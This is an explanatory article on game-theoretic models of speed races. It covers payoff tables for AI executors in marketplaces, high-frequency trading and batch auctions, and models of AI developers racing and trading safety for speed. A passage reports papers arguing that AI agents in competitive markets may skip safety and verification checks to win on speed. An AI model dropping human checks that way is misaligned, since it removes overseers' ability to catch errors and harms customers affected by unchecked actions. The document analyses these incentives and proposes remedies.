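# Game-theoretic models of speed races and stable mutual restraint

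## What a speed race is and the games used to model it

A speed race is a contest in which acting or building sooner than a rival wins a larger share of something both sides want. Checking for mistakes takes time, so a side that stops to check may lose to one that does not. Each side then has a reason to drop its checks, even if both would prefer that both kept them. Restraint here means choosing a slower pace than one could, usually to leave time for checking. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the standard tool for working out when restraint can last. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this question practical, because firms and armed forces now let AI systems act faster than a person can review, and because companies and states compete to build more capable systems.

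Suppose two contractors sell repairs through the same online marketplace. Each uses an AI executor, an AI system that carries out instructions without a person approving each step, to read customers' requests, set prices and commit the firm to jobs. Either firm could have an employee read every offer before it goes out, which would catch the occasional absurd price or impossible date. But this would take perhaps ten minutes, during which the customer would see only the rival's offer.

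The harm from the delay depends on how customers choose, and some customers will be AI systems too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought on behalf of consumers while other agents sold on behalf of restaurants and contractors. The buying agents accepted the first proposal to arrive in 60 to 100 percent of cases and usually accepted almost no third proposals. The preference for first proposals was weakest when the model GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but they still won 60 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent for third proposals. A business in such a market gains more from quick replies than from a better offer, and Bansal and colleagues warned of "an arms race for response speed". The simulated sellers did not race, because they did not learn from past sales or adjust to them, so the experiment measured the reward for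 speed but not how firms would respond to it.

The buying agents of 2025 may also have been unusually hasty, but it is unclear whether the reward for answering first has since shrunk. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 hotel bookings to make. Five of the weaker models nearly always took the first hotel listed, while the other 23 chose by the hotels' features, in most cases price and quality. But each PriceBench task shows all its hotels at once, so it doesn't test whether a model would wait for a later offer. The stronger models in the Magentic market were also indifferent to list order, yet they still accepted the first proposal that arrived.

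Where speed is rewarded, human checks are an obvious thing to cut. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that in markets of AI agents, verification adds delay and computing cost, so agents may skip expensive safety checks to beat others on price or response time. It proposes mandatory checks for tasks such as financial transactions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing costs. It argues that the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of having a person verify the result, and that firms under pressure to automate deploy unverified systems instead of slowing down. Both papers argue from incentives, but whether a particular firm gains by dropping its check depends on how much of an advantage speed gives, how bad a mistake can be, and what its rival is doing. A small game can show how these factors interact.

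### Speed of acting and speed of building

The contractors are racing over how fast a system acts. That time is measured in minutes here and in microseconds for a trading program. The check is usually a person's approval, and the contest may repeat thousands of times a day. Developers can also race to build new systems, which takes months. The checks in that race are testing and safety research, and a player may get to run it only once.

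A policy can slow the race to act without slowing the race to build, or the reverse. Requiring a human to approve every military strike slows action but doesn't limit how fast laboratories build new systems. Pausing the training of new models slows building but lets the systems already in use keep acting at full speed. The same tables can describe either race, but the quantities in them stand for different things, so evidence about one race is weak evidence about the other. For example, AI shopping agents favour the first reply, but we can infer very little from that about what a state would gain by being first to a more capable AI system.

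### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Game theorists describe a contest by its players (the parties who choose), the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how good the player considers the outcome, and it can reflect things other than money, including concern for others.

A dominant choice is one that is best whatever the rival does. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of AI risk scenarios written as games, gives an equivalent definition, in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's. An equilibrium need not be good for any player.

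The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game with a bad equilibrium. It is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) uses four letters for the payoffs, which also apply to a race. A fast player gets T (temptation) against a slow one, who gets S (sucker). Each player gets R (reward) if both are slow and P (punishment) if both are fast. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Going fast is then the dominant strategy for each side, yet both would be better off if both were slow.

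Small changes in that ordering give different games. If R is larger than T and P is still larger than S, each side prefers to match its rival, slow against slow and fast against fast. This is an assurance game, which many authors call a stag hunt after a fable of two hunters who can catch a stag only together. If T is still the largest but S is larger than P, each side prefers to be fast when the rival is slow and slow when the rival is fast. This game is called chicken, after the contest between drivers who head straight for each other.

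A description of a race may not be enough to identify the game that models it. "Two rivals are each tempted to cut corners" is compatible with a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or chicken, and only the sizes of the gains and losses determine which one applies. Cobben and colleagues used a language model to compare six standard games with each of the 604 entries in a large catalogue of AI risks that involve several parties acting strategically. The average entry fitted three of the games, though this figure is rough because the model was instructed to match generously.

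### A model with one prize and one disaster

The following model is an illustration, with round numbers that estimate nothing. Two players compete for a prize worth V. At equal speed they split it equally, V/2 each. A fast player facing a slow one takes a share w, larger than a half, and leaves 1 − w. The speed gain, which is what a player wins by being fast instead of slow before any losses from errors, is therefore

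g = (w − 1/2)V.

Speed also brings a risk of a shared disaster, which harms all players no matter who caused it. For the contractors, it might be so many bad bookings that customers leave the marketplace for good. The disaster lowers each player's payoff by D. Its probability is p1 if exactly one player is fast, p2 if both are, and zero if both are slow. One player's expected payoffs are as follows, and the rival's are symmetric.

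| | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | V/2 | V/2 − g − p1·D |
| Fast | V/2 + g − p1·D | V/2 − p2·D |

Suppose the rival is slow. Going fast gains g and brings in a risk that was not there before, at an expected cost of p1·D. So fast pays against a slow rival if

g > p1·D.

Now suppose the rival is fast. The player bears the risk p1 already, through no choice of its own. Going fast wins back the g it was losing and raises the risk from p1 to p2. So fast pays against a fast rival if

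g > (p2 − p1)·D.

The two tests can come out four ways.

| Fast pays against a slow rival | Fast pays against a fast rival | Game | Equilibria, if nobody randomises |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | prisoner's dilemma | both fast |
| no | yes | assurance game | both slow, and also both fast |
| yes | no | chicken | one fast and one slow, either way round |
| no | no | slow is the dominant choice | both slow |

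Whether restraint is an equilibrium, and why, depends on the game. Where going slow is a dominant strategy, a player holds back whatever the rival does. In an assurance game, restraint must be mutual, because each side goes slow only if it expects the other to. In equilibrium, only one side holds back in chicken, and neither does in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Let V = 10 and w = 0.9, so that g = 4. A 90 percent share for the faster firm is not unreasonably high, since first proposals won 60 to 100 percent in the Magentic market, though three sellers competed there instead of two. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent with one fast firm and 15 percent with two (p1 = 0.10, p2 = 0.15), and let D be each firm's loss in a disaster. Against a slow rival, going fast is the better choice if 0.10·D is less than 4, or D is below 40. Against a fast rival, it is the better choice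 if 0.05·D is less than 4, or D is below 80. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if D is below 40 and an assurance game if D is between 40 and 80. Above 80, going slow is dominant.

With D = 20 the payoffs are these, firm A's first in each cell.

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slow | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| A fast | 7, −1 | 2, 2 |

If B checks its offers, A gets 7 by not checking and 5 by checking. If B does not check, A gets 2 by not checking and −1 by checking. A therefore does better by not checking in either case, and the same is true for B, so neither checks and each gets 2. Both would have got 5 if they had checked. They split the orders evenly either way, so the difference of 3 is exactly the expected loss from the disaster (0.15 × 20).

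With D = 60 nothing about the market has changed except the size of the possible disaster.

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slow | 5, 5 | −5, 3 |
| A fast | 3, −5 | −4, −4 |

Firm A now prefers to check if B checks (5 against 3) and prefers not to check if B doesn't (−4 against −5). The game therefore has two equilibria: both firms check and go slow, or both skip the check and go fast. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should go slow if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that B will too. At D = 45, closer to the point where the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, that chance would have to be at least about 78 percent.

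The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule for a player who has no idea what the rival will do and so treats both choices as equally likely. That player goes fast if T + P exceeds R + S, in which case game theorists call the fast equilibrium risk-dominant. In this model, that happens when D is below 2g/p2, or about 53. When D is between 40 and 53, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but two uninformed firms would probably not reach it.

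When D = 100, a fast firm facing a slow one gets −1 and the slow firm gets −9. If both are fast, each gets −10. Firm A stays slow even when B is fast and takes nine-tenths of the orders, because speeding up would win back 4 for A but add 5 to its expected loss.

These results also depend on the speed gain, g. If customers cared less about who answers first and w were 0.6, g would be 1, and the two thresholds would drop from 40 and 80 to 10 and 20. A marketplace that made buyers wait and compare offers could encourage restraint as much as a much larger disaster would, and at less expense.

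Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. The first is that all the harm from error comes as a shared disaster. Many errors hurt mainly the firm that made them, and including these private losses would weaken the case for speed in both tests. The second is that the prize is fixed, which guarantees that both players do better when both are slow than when both are fast. In practice, speed can add value, since someone with a burst pipe benefits from a quick reply and patients gain if a medicine arrives a year earlier. If mutual speed gave each player an extra benefit larger than p2·D, both would be better off when both are fast. A game in which fast is dominant and both players also prefer mutual speed to mutual slowness is called deadlock, and people who oppose slowing AI development sometimes have something like it in mind.

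### How much risk the second fast player adds

The game is an assurance game when g is less than p1·D but greater than (p2 − p1)·D. This is possible only if p2 − p1 is smaller than p1, meaning that the second fast player adds less risk than the first. Chicken requires the second to add more risk than the first. If both add the same risk, then as D rises past g/p1, the game changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which going slow is the dominant strategy.

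Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, found the assurance pattern in a problem that does not involve a race. Two airlines each decide whether to pay for screening checked bags. Screening removes the danger from an airline's own bags but not from bags that transfer from the other airline. In their example, screening costs 95 and a plane is worth 1,000. An unscreened bag of the airline's own destroys the plane with probability 0.1, and a bag from an unscreened partner does so with probability 0.2. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 100, which is more than it costs. If the other airline does not screen, screening saves only 80, because there is a one-in-five chance that a transferred bag would destroy the plane anyway, and the airline does better not to screen. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which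 neither does. At a screening cost somewhat above 100, the airlines would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

The screening cost corresponds to the speed gain g, the 100 to p1·D, and the 80 to (p2 − p1)·D. An airline that skips screening saves money without taking passengers from its partner, but a contractor who skips the check takes the partner's orders, so being the only one to go slow does more harm in a race.

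The argument that disaster strikes only once applies to any race with a shared disaster, but by itself it produces an assurance game for only a narrow range of D. Suppose each fast firm independently has a 10 percent chance of wrecking the marketplace. Then p2 is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the second firm adds 9 percentage points to the first firm's 10, and the assurance game covers only values of D from 40 to about 44. For a wide range, the risks have to overlap. They would if both firms ran their executors on the same underlying model, so that a single hidden flaw would surface whichever firm went fast. With p2 = 0.11, the range runs from 40 to 400. But the closer p2 is to p1, the less a firm reduces the risk by holding back alone, and at p2 = p1 it does not reduce the risk at all, whatever the stakes.

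Adding more players has the same effect. Kunreuther and Heal also model a computer network in which one infected machine can infect all the others. With the probabilities from their airline example, their formula for a network of ten machines makes protecting one's own machine worth about 13 when nobody else protects theirs and 100 when everybody else does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two tests to speed of building. In its model, states choose between racing to artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant field) and pausing. The paper calculates how much harm a loss of control must do for a state to pause when its rival pauses, and how much for it to pause when its rival races. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize, and little uncertainty about the technology,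 its formulas put these thresholds at about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of winning. Below the lower threshold both states race, and above the upper one both pause whatever the other does. Between the two, the states are in an assurance game, which the paper calls the world of Trust.

That band is wide because, in their model, a second racer adds little risk. They assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. A lone racer wins about 82 percent of the time, so the overall risk is roughly 12 percent. If both race, a racer is sure to win and the risk is 15 percent, which is less than 3 points higher. This calculation assumes that only the winner's care matters, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might still build its own system. If that system could also cause the catastrophe, the second racer would add more risk and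 the band would shrink.

Their model also has an outcome in which a state that is well ahead can pause out of fear of catastrophe while the laggard races to catch up. This outcome cannot be the only equilibrium in a payoff table with two identical players.

Chicken arises when one slow player protects both sides. Suppose that if at least one contractor has people reading its offers, someone will notice erratic prices on the marketplace and raise the alarm. If both contractors use unwatched executors that respond to each other's prices, nobody will. Let p1 stay at 0.10 and p2 rise to 0.30, so that the second fast firm adds twice as much risk as the first, and let D = 30.

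| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slow | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| A fast | 6, −2 | −4, −4 |

Both firms going slow is no longer stable, because either can raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by dropping its check. Both going fast is not stable either, because either can raise its payoff from −4 to −2 by restoring its check. One firm ends up checking for both and loses most of its orders, so each would prefer that the other do it. If they cannot settle who checks and choose at random, in equilibrium each goes fast one time in three, and both go fast at once one time in nine. Kunreuther and Heal describe the same logic in vaccination, where a person has less reason to get vaccinated the more other people have done so. With these probabilities, the game is chicken when D is between 20 and 40. Below 20 it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 40 going slow is dominant.

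### What a single table omits

In a one-shot table, the players choose once and at the same time. In practice, contractors send offers all day and a laboratory can speed up next month if its rival does, so the prospect of a later response may hold a player back today. Nor can a single round show a war of attrition, in which continuing hurts both sides and each hopes the other will stop first. Moves can also be hidden, as when a firm sees its rival's offers arrive but not whether anyone read them. Cobben and colleagues, whose scenarios are all one-shot, accept that timing, reputation and private information are missing, but reply that the single round still determines the conflict played out in any longer game. That is a fair answer about incentives, but it does not cover doubts about the rival, because each player in these tables knows the other's payoffs exactly. Two firms that both put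 the disaster at 60 would gladly stay slow together if each knew the other's view. But if neither can prove its view and each suspects that the other puts the disaster at only 20, each must expect the other to go fast in any case, and its own best reply is then to go fast as well.

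## The prisoner's dilemma in high-speed trading

The best-documented speed race that fits the prisoner's dilemma takes place on stock exchanges. Trading firms run programs that buy and sell without a person approving each order, and they spend heavily to act a few millionths of a second before their rivals. Economists have modelled this race in detail and measured it from an exchange's own records, and some have proposed changing the rules to end it.

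### Why public news starts a race

Most exchanges use a continuous limit order book. A trader sends a limit order, which is an offer to buy or sell a certain quantity at a certain price. The offer stands until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

Liquidity providers are firms that keep standing offers to buy and to sell, so that investors can trade whenever they like. Suppose a share is worth 1,000 pence and a provider offers to buy at 999 and to sell at 1,001. The gap between the two prices is the bid-ask spread, and the provider earns half of it, one penny, from each investor who trades. Then news arrives that makes the share worth 1,010. The provider wants to cancel its offer to sell at 1,001, and every other trading firm wants to buy at that price before the provider cancels. Traders call buying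 at the outdated price sniping. Even if all the firms saw the news together and reacted equally fast, one message has to come first, so either a sniper gains 9 pence or the provider cancels in time.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) traced the prize to this first-come, first-served rule. A sniper profits from news that everyone has, whereas in classic theories of trading a firm profits by knowing something that others don't. Often the news is just a price change in another market. For example, when S&P 500 futures move in Chicago, offers in New York for funds that track the index are out of date until somebody updates them.

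### Who pays for speed

In the model of Budish and colleagues, each trading firm decides whether to pay for faster equipment. One firm then posts offers as the liquidity provider, and the rest wait to snipe. Firms can swap roles, so in equilibrium the two roles must be equally profitable, which determines the spread.

To see how, suppose that nine investors a minute come to trade the share in the example, and that once a minute news moves its value by 10 pence, up or down. Let h be half the spread. The provider collects 9h a minute from investors, and each piece of news puts 10 − h at stake. With N equally fast firms, the provider loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N. It also gives up the 1/N chance of winning that it would have had as a sniper. Together these cost it the whole 10 − h, so the two roles pay the same when

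9h = 10 − h,

which gives h = 1, the penny in the example. More generally, let a be the number of investors and b the number of news items per minute, s the spread, and J the size of the jump in value. Then

a · s/2 = b · Pr(J > s/2) · E[J − s/2 | J > s/2].

The right-hand side is the sniping prize. It counts only jumps larger than half the spread, because smaller ones aren't worth sniping. In the example it is 9 pence a minute.

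Firms keep buying speed as long as an equal share of the prize covers the cost. If the prize is 9 pence a minute and speed costs each firm 1.5 pence a minute, six firms buy it, since 9/6 = 1.5. Together they spend the full 9 pence, all of which investors pay through the spread, so the firms only break even.

The formula for the prize includes neither the number of firms nor their speed. If the equipment cost half as much, twelve firms would race for the same 9 pence, whereas in most markets more competitors would drive the profit from a mispriced offer towards zero. If a firm's rivals became ten times faster, it would have to do the same to keep its place, and the prize would still be 9 pence.

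With only two trading firms, the race fits into a table like those in the previous section. If speed costs 3 pence a minute, two slow firms split the 9-pence prize and get 4.5 each. If only one firm is fast, it wins every race and keeps 9 − 3 = 6, while the slow firm gets nothing. Two fast firms also split the prize, but each pays 3 for its equipment and keeps 4.5 − 3 = 1.5.

| | B slow | B fast |
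|---|---|---|
| A slow | 4.5, 4.5 | 0, 6 |
| A fast | 6, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A trader gains 4.5 from being fast whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when speed costs more than 0 but less than 4.5.

An agreement to stay slow would help the two trading firms but nobody else. The races would be slower, but someone would still win each one, and investors would still pay 9 pence a minute. A reform would help investors only if it removed the profit from winning a race.

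### Evidence from the exchanges

Budish and colleagues tested the prediction about competition using a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York, both of which track the S&P 500. In 2005, exploitable price gaps between the two lasted a median of 97 milliseconds. By 2011, the median was 7 milliseconds, but the median profit had hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. These gaps opened about 800 times a day, more often when prices were volatile, and were worth roughly $75 million a year for this one pair. Firms paid a good deal for small gains in speed. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a privately built $300 million cable project from 2010 that cut about 3 milliseconds from the round trip between Chicago and the New York area.

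A whole market is hard to judge from one pair of securities. Ordinary exchange data don't help much because they record the winner's trade but not the losers' failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, instead used all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race whenever at least two participants went for the same price at almost the same moment and at least one was too late.

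The researchers found an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been fewer than four a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for each of these shares and accounted for 22 percent of the day's trading volume.

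A typical race was worth only about £2. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races act like a tax of about 0.005 percent on trading, and that ending them would cut investors' trading costs, as measured by the spread, by 17 percent. Extrapolated to stock markets worldwide, the total value of races is about $5 billion a year.

These estimates depend on what counts as a race. Under narrower and wider definitions, the saving ranges from 7 to 42 percent and the global prize from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The saving is calculated from the model, since no exchange in the data had switched to different rules. The $5 billion is the amount firms race for, and they waste at most that much because some of it ends up as profit.

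The pattern of winners fits the model fairly well. Six firms won 82 percent of the races and made most of the losing attempts, as one would expect if a few firms had bought about the same speed and luck decided between them. The model fits less well with the finding that about a fifth of races lost money for the winner when Aquilina and colleagues valued the trade a second later, so some firms were racing on signals that turned out to be wrong.

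### Taking away the prize

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. Each exchange would collect orders for a short interval, for example a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Orders that arrive within the same interval would count as simultaneous.

Frequent auctions remove the prize in two ways. First, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals gains from its speed only if the news comes in the last 10 microseconds before an auction. With auctions every tenth of a second, that happens to one piece of news in 10,000. For all other news, the provider has time to cancel. Second, if the provider fails to cancel, the snipers have to outbid one another. In the example, each of them would pay up to 1,010 pence for the share on offer at 1,001, so competition pushes the auction price up to 1,010 and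 the provider loses nothing.

Tiny speed differences are then nearly worthless, and faster equipment still costs money, so a firm does best not to buy it, whatever its rival does. Firms therefore don't have to trust their rivals or inspect their equipment. Large speed differences still matter under the rule, because a firm that needed half a second to react would be several auctions behind.

A delay is a simpler change, but it doesn't necessarily end the race. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). If the sniper's order and the provider's cancellation are delayed equally, they still arrive in the same sequence. Exempting cancellations from the delay would give the provider time to cancel before the sniper's order arrives.

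### Why exchanges keep the old rules

If batch auctions save investors money, an exchange that offered them should attract business. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) asked why the large exchanges haven't done so. Their answer starts with how exchanges earn money. In 2015, the three main US exchange groups charged an average trading fee of $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade. These groups earned an estimated $675 million to $790 million that year from selling speed, through fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to the exchanges' own.

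In their model, if only one exchange switches to batch auctions, it wins all the trading because its spreads are narrower, and it can charge a fee for this. If a second exchange also switches, competition drives both their fees to zero, and nobody can sell speed any more. This is another prisoner's dilemma, this time among exchanges. Each exchange does at least as well by switching as by staying, whatever the others do, but all of them earn more if none switches.

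If exchanges faced this dilemma only once, they should all switch. But they compete year after year, and Budish, Lee and Shim show that they can keep the old rules in equilibrium if each expects the others to copy a switch. For this to work, an exchange's lasting income from speed must be worth more than the profit it could make before the others copied it. With three exchanges and six fast trading firms, Budish, Lee and Shim's formulas imply that the exchanges together collect less than 30 percent of the sniping prize. In the running example that is less than 2.7 pence a minute, so at least one exchange gets less than 0.9 pence. A lone exchange with batch auctions would earn more than 7.5 pence a minute. A head start worth 12 percent of the value of all future trading would therefore be enough to make one of the three switch, but software rules are easy to copy, so the head start could be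 much shorter than that.

Here, cooperation among the exchanges keeps the wasteful design in place, and investors pay for it. Whether stable cooperation is good depends on who is outside the group and how it affects them.

The historical record is consistent with this account but too limited to prove it. The Chicago Stock Exchange, which had little speed income to lose, proposed a delay that would have protected providers from snipers. Larger exchanges opposed the plan, and the group that owns the New York Stock Exchange bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. The cost and uncertainty of getting a regulator's approval could also explain why few exchanges propose such changes. Budish, Lee and Shim conclude that regulators needn't impose batch auctions. They suggest lowering the cost of entry or temporarily barring imitators, and roughly calculate that a bar of one or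 two years might be enough.

*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that major exchanges had still not adopted frequent batch auctions, though some had tried related ideas. In Europe, several venues run periodic auctions alongside their continuous order books. These auctions haven't displaced continuous trading, although the model might suggest that they would. However, that prediction assumes that investors can search every exchange at no cost, an assumption Budish, Lee and Shim base on US regulations. Batch auctions could also be used in cryptocurrency trading. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) models trading at one-second intervals on the Ethereum blockchain, with timing like that of a batch auction.

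### What waiting costs

Romero notes that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. The argument has some merit, because a provider that can update its offers quickly takes less risk by leaving them open. It can therefore offer better prices, and an investor who wants to sell now doesn't have to wait for a buyer. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has made markets cheaper to use, but add that most of the savings seem to have come by the middle of the 2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Investors gained a lot when computers replaced brokers, but it is much harder to see what they gain when an order arrives 10 microseconds sooner, if another firm would have sent the same order anyway.

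Batching also has costs. Prices go stale while traders wait through long intervals, and some sniping remains with very short ones, so *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the total cost as U-shaped in interval length. But *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* summarises work by Wah and Wellman, who found that batching has a benefit beyond stopping snipers, since buyers and sellers who arrive a moment apart can meet in the same auction.

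The empirical results conflict. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) describes a study by Zhang and Ibikunle (2023) in which auctions held more than once a second reduced providers' losses to better-informed traders, as the theory predicts, but relative spreads also widened and prices became less efficient, which it does not predict. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) reports that Jusselin and colleagues (2021) used data from the exchange group Euronext to calculate the best auction length and concluded that auctions often do better than continuous books. Where auctions run beside a continuous market, traders can move between the two, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the auction from the effect of who chose to use it. There is therefore a strong case that batching stops the race, but a weaker one that it would save investors the full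 17 percent.

### From trading programs to AI executors

The two contractors in the previous section also face a first-come, first-served rule, applied by their customers' buying agents. Their marketplace could use the same remedy by collecting offers for a fixed period and then showing them to the customer all at once. The period would have to be long compared with the check it is meant to protect. A tenth of a second is plenty for trading programs but gives a person no time to read anything. With hourly rounds and a ten-minute check, a firm that checks would be late only for requests made in the last ten minutes of the hour, or one in six, and the marketplace could hold those for the next round. Customers with urgent jobs, such as a burst pipe, would object to the wait, so those jobs might need a different rule. The marketplace's owner might also object if it earned money by selling faster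 access.

The payoffs carry over less well. Speed in trading mostly wastes money. It also carries some risk, because faulty software can ruin the firm that runs it, and Budish, Cramton and Shim told the US futures regulator in a letter that batching would end the incentive to give up robust code for speed. But their model contains no shared disaster, so D is zero and fear of disaster gives firms no reason to hold back. AI executors that could wreck a whole marketplace, or do worse, might put their owners in an assurance game. Trading firms' behaviour is good evidence that companies will race when racing costs them money, but it is poor evidence of what they would do if racing endangered all of them.

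Batch auctions also need an intermediary that can decide which orders count as simultaneous. An exchange can do this because it handles every order placed there. Armed forces that let AI systems act at machine speed have no such intermediary. Neither do developers racing to build new systems, and their leads last for months, too long for any auction interval to make them worthless.

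## The case that AI companies and states are in a prisoner's dilemma

Developers of advanced AI have no exchange above them that could make a small lead worthless, and many observers conclude that none of them can safely slow down their building. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. On this view, the first to build AGI gains a lead that others may never close, so a company or state that stops to check its systems lets a less careful rival get there first. Promises to slow down don't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other side keeps its own. Restraint therefore needs an outside enforcer. A government could enforce restraint among its companies, but the United States and China have no authority above them to do the same.

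In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the hope for an AI safety treaty "seems fanciful to me." The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as an example of how people explain why AI development continues despite public unease. It cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly.

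*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this view as a payoff table in which racing is the dominant choice for both sides, then objects that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. That objection does not apply in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent races in any case. The dispute is therefore about whether the payoffs have this form, and several models are meant to derive them from the way developers trade safety for speed.

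### How competition wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the earliest of these models. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

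Take the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than seeing an equally careful rival win. On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that event its AI is now more likely to fail, by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s·e/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

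The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, it is zero for two teams and 60 percent for five.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each expects to win less often, and so to be harmed less often by its own carelessness, while the reward for skimping on safety stays the same. A larger µ makes the race safer because it means that teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

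Knowledge of capabilities makes disaster more likely in this model. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is careless only when all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, so a close second makes it careless, however capable both are.

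The rule that fewer teams are safer also has an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Adding teams then makes it less likely that a weak team wins. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams but 1.3 percent with five.

### Luck and the size of the gap

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain, which is hard to believe of research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of the model but made the contest one between two states and added luck. Their parameter m, which they call decisiveness, controls how much a lead counts. A state whose score is k wins against a rival with score k′ with probability

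e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′)),

where e is now the mathematical constant. A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10, and 99 percent if m is 50. *Racing to the Precipice* is the limit in which m is infinite.

Luck makes the race safer in most cases, because a state has little reason to give up safety for a lead that may not matter. Luck also changes the finding about knowledge. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues computed, the second effect is larger only when m is above about 6, so at lower values public information makes the race safer than private information does.

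The historical case for the model is the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and the United States began to spend heavily. It pressed on to the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the claim that states take more risk once progress becomes predictable. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain the hurry just as well.

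The missile race of the 1950s better illustrates what a state may do when it can't see its rival. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4.

A single-round model can't show what happens when a state that is behind has time to catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states learn about a technology over many periods, and each can wait or deploy in any period. If a state deploys the most powerful version it can build, it is more likely to win than with a version it understands better, but also more likely to cause a disaster. If it waits until it has mastered the technology, it runs no risk of causing one, but its rival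 may have won by then. A disaster gives each state a payoff of −1, losing the race gives −e, and winning gives 0, where e is again enmity and is always less than 1.

In this model, a close race is sometimes safer than a lopsided one. If enmity is moderate or the weaker state's technology is poor, that state waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. If enmity is high and its technology gives it a real chance of winning, it deploys at once because it expects to lose otherwise. In that case, catching up makes it more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. So holding a rival back, for example through export controls, could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much the rival fears losing and whether it is far enough behind to give up.

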